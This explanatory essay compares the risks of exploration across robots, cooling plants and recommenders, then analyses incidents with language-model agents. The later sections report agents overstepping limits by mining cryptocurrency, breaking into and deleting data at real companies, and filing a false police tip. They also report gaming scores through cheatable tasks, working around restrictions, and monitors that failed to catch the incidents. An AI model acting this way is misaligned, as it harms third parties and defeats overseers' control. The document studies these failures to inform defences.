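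The world model still has to learn from examples of collisions, but these come from a conventional simulator. For each group of tasks, the researchers used 750 simulated attempts with collisions and 750 without. To adapt the system to physical robots, they added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe ones.

They then tested the policies on Franka robot arms in five tasks, with a box placed in the way and ten trials per task:

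| Policy | Completed | Completed without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| WoVR, trained in a world model without a safety constraint | 33 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| SafeDojo | 38 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

WoVR learned to finish far more tasks than the starting policy, but it touched the box in 22 of its 33 successful trials. SafeDojo touched it in 3 of 38. When training did not account for contacts, better performance therefore led to more of them among successful trials, as in Safety Gym. The counts exclude contacts during failed trials, and ten trials per task is a small sample.

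In simulated tests, SafeDojo's practice in imagination helped less when tasks had more steps or obstacles were moved. On tasks with two objects to put away in succession, it completed 45% of attempts, 34% of them safely, the same as the starting policy. When the researchers moved the obstacles to new places along the path, its average rate of safe success was 49.6%, compared with 49.5% for a competing method that didn't use a world model. Errors in the predicted videos build up over long sequences, so the agent may practise in a future that would never happen. The safety network also learns only whether contact occurs, so it cannot distinguish a light touch from a blow.

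### Cooling a data centre

Google used bounded random exploration in a working industrial plant several years before these robot trials. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that learned to regulate temperature and airflow on a large server floor after a few hours of exploration. The agent controlled the fan speeds and the flow of chilled water in the air-cooling units (*Reinforcement Learning Applications*, 2019).

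In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent explored by letting each control setting take a random walk within a safe range taken from past operation. If there were no records, the range started narrow and could expand later. A second limit restricted the change between steps, because large swings might damage the equipment.

Suppose a fan may run at 40% to 80% of full speed and change by at most two percentage points per step. If the agent drew a new speed from the whole range at each step, the speed would change by about 13 points on average. With the random walk, it changes by one point per step on average, yet after 100 steps it will typically be about 11 points from where it began. The agent still encounters a wide range of conditions, and the operators have time to react if a temperature starts to rise.

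The agent used the resulting data to fit a linear model of how the settings affect later temperatures and airflow. It then chose settings by *model-predictive control*, which calculates the best settings for several steps ahead, applies the first of them and repeats the calculation with new measurements. Random exploration worked here because every change in a fan or valve produced sensor readings that helped to fit the model, so the agent didn't have to find a long correct sequence of actions by chance.

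According to University of Waterloo course slides on *Data center cooling using model predictive control*, the controller was more cost-effective than controllers built on data collected without exploration. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) puts the cost reduction at 17.9%.

The robot neck also had a permitted range and a maximum change per step, but its tendons still wore. Such limits protect a machine only if the permitted steps are small and slow enough for it. Records of past operation can show which fan speeds are safe, but they may contain little evidence about the effect of thousands of rapid reversals.

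Some later systems reduce the need for new trials. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* also cites a 2025 deployment by Zhan and others, in which a policy trained on recorded data saved 14% to 21% of energy in a working data centre. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes other safeguards from recent research on plant control, including explicit constraints, the removal of unsafe actions from the agent's choices, and checks that its predictions respect basic physics. The reported energy savings show that these systems can be useful, but not how close a plant came to overheating.

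### Recommendations and search results

A website can often choose at random without doing much harm. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, treat ranking search results as a one-step bandit problem, in which the list is the action and the clicks are the reward. A poor list wastes a little of one person's time, and the system can show a better one a moment later.

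Designers can also calculate the maximum loss in advance. Suppose the existing system follows its usual policy 95% of the time and picks at random otherwise. If rewards are never negative, it keeps at least 95% of its average reward, however bad the random choices are. The same calculation fails for a robot near a staircase, because one random step can wipe out all later rewards.

Random choices also make the system's records more useful. Suppose the old policy showed a result 10% of the time and a new policy would show it 50% of the time. An analyst can estimate how the new policy would perform by counting each recorded click on that result five times. If the old policy never showed the result, there are no clicks to reweight. Under ε-greedy exploration with ε set to 0.1 and ten possible results, every result has at least a 1% chance of appearing, so no click needs a weight above 100.

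Jagerman and colleagues developed an algorithm called SEA that learns from the records of the system in use. It switches to the new policy only when a cautious estimate of that policy's reward is at least as high as an optimistic estimate of the current policy's reward. They call a policy "safe" if it performs at least as well as the existing system, which they assume is harmless.

The tests of SEA used simulated clicks on collections of search queries. On one collection, when the clicks were almost random, ordinary online learning performed worse than the existing ranking at first, while SEA correctly kept the existing ranking. On two others with equally noisy clicks, SEA never switched from the existing ranking, so it missed improvements that the less cautious methods found.

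New items are harder because the existing policy has no record of them. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025), Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues tested ways to introduce new items while keeping at least 95% of the existing policy's average reward. Neither experiment used live users. One simulated ratings with a model based on the MovieLens film data. The other, which they call a real-world experiment, used a collection of labelled documents and treated 2,000 of 10,000 labels as new items.

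In the document experiment, two existing methods that learned from records broke the limit in all 30 runs at each of three quality levels for the starting policy. Their average rewards were 56% to 84% of the starting policy's. A model trained without data on a new item can badly overestimate the item's value, and the learned policy then recommends it often.

Kiyohara and colleagues propose DEPSUE, a method that replaces the policy a few times and lets each replacement use up any surplus from the earlier ones. If the policies must average at least 95 points and the first earns 105, the second may earn as little as 85. DEPSUE showed more new items when it had more chances to update the policy, and it met the required average in almost every run.

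The simplest method was competitive. It followed the existing policy 95% of the time and otherwise chose uniformly among new items, which lowered the average reward by about 1% to 2%. It never broke the limit, as the earlier calculation guarantees. When the starting policy was good, this method showed new items 5% of the time, while DEPSUE showed them 2.4% of the time with five deployments and broke the limit in 2 of 30 runs. When the starting policy was poor, DEPSUE did better on both reward and novelty.

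Live services do explore, and Kiyohara and colleagues cite a large online experiment from 2021 by Chen and others in which techniques for exploring users' interests improved long-term engagement. But a limit on average reward can miss rare harms. Suppose a service makes 100 million recommendations a day and chooses 5% of them at random. If one random choice in a million does serious harm, that is five cases a day, and the average number of clicks will barely change. Small stakes for most users therefore justify random choices only if the service has first removed items that could seriously hurt someone.

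### Which kind of complexity matters

The cases differ in all four parts of task complexity:

| Case | Horizon | Available actions | Hazards | Mistakes that nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot neck | about 150 steps per attempt | changes in four forces | mainly tendon wear | worn tendons don't recover |
| Robot inserting a plug | 250–1,000 steps in the hardest phase | 14 numbers per step | collisions, damaged parts | a person can reset the objects, but breakage is lasting |
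| Cooling plant | continuous operation | fan speeds and water flow | overheating, equipment damage | few, if operators react in time |
| Search ranking | one step | ten results have 3.6 million orders | poor or harmful results | few, for ordinary queries |

Ranking has by far the most possible actions, yet it tolerates random choices well. The cooling plant runs indefinitely, but its agent could explore at random because every step was informative and the limits kept it away from known dangers. The robot neck had a short task and only four forces to control, yet ordinary noise was wearing it out. In these cases, the danger of random exploration depends more on the hazards and on whether the damage is permanent than on the length of the task or the number of actions.

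A long horizon still matters indirectly, because longer practice causes more wear and, as with the combination lock, creates more chances for an accident. The 2026 systems counter this by starting with a trained policy, keeping people nearby and practising only the difficult phase, so they provide little direct evidence of the damage that unrestricted exploration would cause on the same tasks.

The comparison is also rough because the cases differ in hardware, algorithms and safeguards. A better test would keep the robot and task the same, add hazards one at a time and measure the damage, but few laboratories would want to pay to repair or replace the robots.

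Failed trials are seldom published, so the record probably overrepresents successes. Raffin and colleagues had a reason to report their robot's damaged tendons, because the damage showed why a new method was needed. A company that stops an experiment after a cooling-plant alarm, or a laboratory that breaks a robot arm before it has any results, has less reason to publish. The published cases show that exploration on real systems can work within tight limits, but they can't be used to calculate how often such trials go wrong.

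## Incident reports: language-model agents acting on real systems

Developers of language-model agents have begun to publish accounts of trials that went wrong, which robot laboratories seldom do. These agents explore very differently from a robot arm making small random movements, and this difference affects how much of the harm we can attribute to exploration.

### Exploring by sampling

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text by training on a huge collection of documents. It can then write a plausible program or a sensible list of commands. Next, the model attempts tasks during reinforcement learning. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by the developers of a coding agent called ROME, describes the usual cycle. The model writes an action and the environment returns a result, and this repeats until the attempt ends. A second stage scores the attempt, and a third adjusts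 the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The updated model then makes the next attempts.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug and two pass the tests, for an average score of 0.25. A basic version of the method weights each attempt by its score minus that average, so a pass counts +0.75 and a failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^8, which is 57% for p = 10% but only 0.08% for p = 1 in 10,000.

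Pretraining makes p large enough. A program that typed 40 characters at random from a keyboard's 95 printable ones would produce a particular 40-character command about once in 10^79 attempts. A language model instead picks from commands that people use in such situations.

The model still samples each fragment of text at random, but the probabilities depend on everything it has written so far. If it happens to write that it should look at what else is on the network, its next few commands will probably do that. Its exploration therefore starts by chance but continues coherently, much as a posterior-sampling agent draws one hypothesis at random and acts on it for a whole episode. This makes multi-step harm much easier to reach by accident than it was for the cleaning robot, which would almost never flood the flat by chance. A language model can carry out a whole harmful sequence after sampling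 a single idea.

The scores may not discourage such an idea. Suppose half of the passing attempts and half of the failing ones also open an unnecessary outside connection, which doesn't affect the tests. In the example above, that is one pass weighted +0.75 and three failures weighted −0.25 each, which add up to zero. On average, training neither strengthens nor weakens the behavior unless somebody scores it separately.

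Researchers disagree about how far sampling can take a model beyond its pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original ones solved more when both had hundreds of attempts. For example, a model might solve each of ten problems once in 100 attempts before training, then solve eight of them every time and the other two never. Its score on a single attempt would rise from 1% to 80%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model would solve 92% of them on average, and the trained one still 80%.

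Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *ProRL*, after training a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original model never solved, no matter how many attempts it had. The two results are compatible if short training mostly selects among abilities the model already has, while long training sometimes adds new ones.

Even the first result is only limited reassurance about safety, because testers could miss rare dangerous plans that are already in the original model. They could in principle find these plans by sampling before training starts, but a plan that appears once in 100,000 attempts has only a 1% chance of showing up in 1,000 tests. A training run with a million attempts would produce it about ten times.

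### ROME

Early one morning, a firewall on Alibaba Cloud alerted the ROME developers to a burst of security violations from their training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a badly configured network or an intruder.

The violations recurred intermittently across several runs. The developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed the agent starting the steps that produced the traffic. It had diverted processors from training to mining, and in the most striking case it had opened a connection to an outside machine that could have let someone bypass the servers' protection against incoming traffic. According to *Let It Flow*, the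 task prompts did not request any of this, and the tasks did not require it.

The developers infer that a language-model agent can spontaneously produce hazardous behaviour while being optimised by reinforcement learning. They call the events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under that optimisation. The traffic is hard to doubt, because a firewall recorded it separately from the agent's logs, but the explanation is easier to dispute. An action is instrumental if it helps achieve some further aim, and the developers give no evidence that mining or the outside connection helped the agent earn rewards. If neither did, we would not expect training to reinforce them. Violations that come and go without a clear pattern look more like actions the agent occasionally sampled than a habit that training was steadily strengthening, although only a count of violations per attempt at each stage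 of training could settle this.

The developers don't report such a count, or how often the model would have done the same before reinforcement learning began. One would need that comparison to blame the training. A third possibility is that something in the task files prompted the agent. The developers drew material from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and a hostile file in one of them could have contained instructions that weren't in the prompt. They later planted such instructions and files in artificial tasks to train the agent to complete the work safely, but they don't discuss whether one had caused the original incident.

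Exploration is therefore a good candidate for the cause, and ROME is the clearest case here of an agent doing something harmful outside its task while it was learning. The harm required a sequence of steps that random keystrokes would never produce. The agent used up computing time and created legal exposure, but the developers report no permanent damage.

### Real targets in a simulated exercise

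On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a secret piece of data on a fictional target's computer. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access.

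Anthropic published a fuller assessment on September 9, which added a fourth incident from January. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work:

- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used access gained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
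- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, and stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic explained the first three incidents as operational failures. The models kept describing the internet as a simulation, so the company concluded that they had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. By September, it no longer thought this explanation was enough and described two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which favoured interpretations of the evidence that let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to continue even when this could do harm.

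The new explanation rests partly on replays of the incidents, in which researchers restarted a model at a chosen point in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, without the preceding hours of work. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The false statement in the prompt may have started the mistake, but it does not fully explain why the model persisted in it.

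Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model stopped its attack, but this may have been luck, since it continued in most replays from earlier points.

All four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company. Under the Hot Mess study's definitions, such a consistent failure would count mostly as bias. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models pursued a goal beyond the assigned exercise. The models were competent and persistent, like the random-goal agent, but people had chosen their goal.

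In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on its own capture-the-flag exercise with Mythos 5. The testers had connected the model on purpose, so a misconfigured network can't explain this case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The protections that normally block cyberattacks were off, as in the other four incidents, because testers want to measure what a model can do without them.

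### Invented tasks on real websites

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, are milder. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got data without the required fee or access token, and used link shorteners to get around limits on a tool for reading web pages. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) noted that the company classed most of the behaviours as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

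In the best-known of these cases, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The page contained no description of a culprit (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

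Of the incidents, this one comes closest to a random-goal agent. The page was chosen at random, and the model made up a goal to suit it and pursued that goal competently. "Persistence" describes the case poorly because no restriction blocked the model. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

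The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the delay unacceptable. A more convincing tip could have taken up detectives' time for most of that period.

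### Learning, or acting on what it had learned

Exploration risk counts only harm done while an agent learns, and only ROME clearly happened during training:

| Case | When it happened | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | reinforcement learning | a harmful plan sampled during training; hostile task files not excluded |
| Four break-ins by Claude models | tests before release | pursuit of the assigned goal, biased reasoning and a false statement about the setting |
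| UK AI Security Institute | outside test with internet access | pursuit of the assigned goal beyond its permitted scope |
| False police tip | automated test | a self-invented goal and a gap in the instructions |
| Other October cases | tests and internal use | mostly working around restrictions |

Exploration may still have contributed indirectly to the later cases. During training, a model can stumble on a way to get a high score without doing the task. Training on that score makes similar attempts more likely, and the model may carry the habit into other settings. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it suspects flawed training tasks, including some that a model could solve only by cheating, contributed to the July incidents. During a month-long freeze in April, the company had flagged more than 10% of the tasks in its main training mix for various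 problems.

To test the idea, researchers trained a large model on 80 real training tasks in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models misbehaved as much. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce long sequences of harmful actions, but it can't establish that cheating caused the July incidents, because the researchers deliberately concentrated the flawed tasks.

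The September investigation found no definitive root cause. Anthropic found biased reasoning in records of reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the tasks weren't directly rewarding it.

### Why the incidents don't add up to a rate

The July review found six test runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had reached real victims (Anthropic's report, quoted in Willison, 2026). In the UK test, the figure was more than one in five, nearly 5,000 times the rate in the July review, although Mythos 5 appears in both.

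Both numbers are correct, but they have different denominators. Anthropic counted runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, even if the model had no open connection or no reason to use one. The UK institute counted runs of an exercise with the connection switched on. A useful rate would count only runs in which the model had access and an incentive to misuse it, and nobody has published that count. Even with the right denominator, 43 runs is a small sample. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

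The incident rate for the October cases cannot be calculated. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed.

Some incidents also go unnoticed. The July search missed the fourth break-in because it had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of reinforcement learning. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but a search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Milder incidents are easier to miss, and Anthropic was still scanning the training environments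 with internet access when it published the October report.

### Closing the sandbox

The usual precaution is a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment where the agent can break things without affecting anyone outside. It gives language models the resets that robots lack. If the agent deletes a database, the operators can load a fresh copy and start again. But when Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records, reloading the exercise could not restore them.

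ROME was supposed to work in such a sandbox. Its developers' system gave each task its own environment, with rules restricting network access, yet the agent's traffic reached outside machines. A firewall outside the training system flagged the traffic. In the July incidents, Anthropic relied mainly on the environment's configuration for protection, and when that was wrong, the models could get out without bypassing any barrier.

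Anthropic has since asked its testing partners to keep cybersecurity tests off the internet by default and to verify this before every evaluation. Partners should also have the model try to escape the sandbox first, under close supervision and without internet access. They should check that the exercise has a solution inside the permitted area, because an agent that can't find one there tends to look elsewhere. As with the combination lock, a longer search gives the agent more chances to do damage.

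The wording of the prompt also matters. Anthropic recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that it has no access. If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the claim of no access is false and may lead the model to conclude that the internet it sees is fake.

A monitor can stop a run when these measures fail, but it may fail for the same reason as the agent. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on that reasoning and also treated the setting as a simulation. Two safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in 100 will together miss one in 10,000 only if their mistakes are unrelated. A monitor that evaluates actions and network traffic without relying on the agent's explanation is less likely to share the agent's mistake.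 Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably catch the behaviours in these incidents.

Agents meant to work on the internet have to leave the sandbox eventually. A cautious sequence would start with copies of websites, move to reading live pages, and then let the agent submit or change things, at first only with a person's approval. Each stage needs its own limits, even reading, because in some of the October cases an agent got data it should have paid for or evaded the limits of its reading tool. The false tip shows the risk of going straight to live forms and relying on a list of forbidden actions.

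In October, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Some of those evaluations had used live access on purpose, to grade Claude on real-world tasks. While access is off, the company can learn less about how its models behave on real websites.
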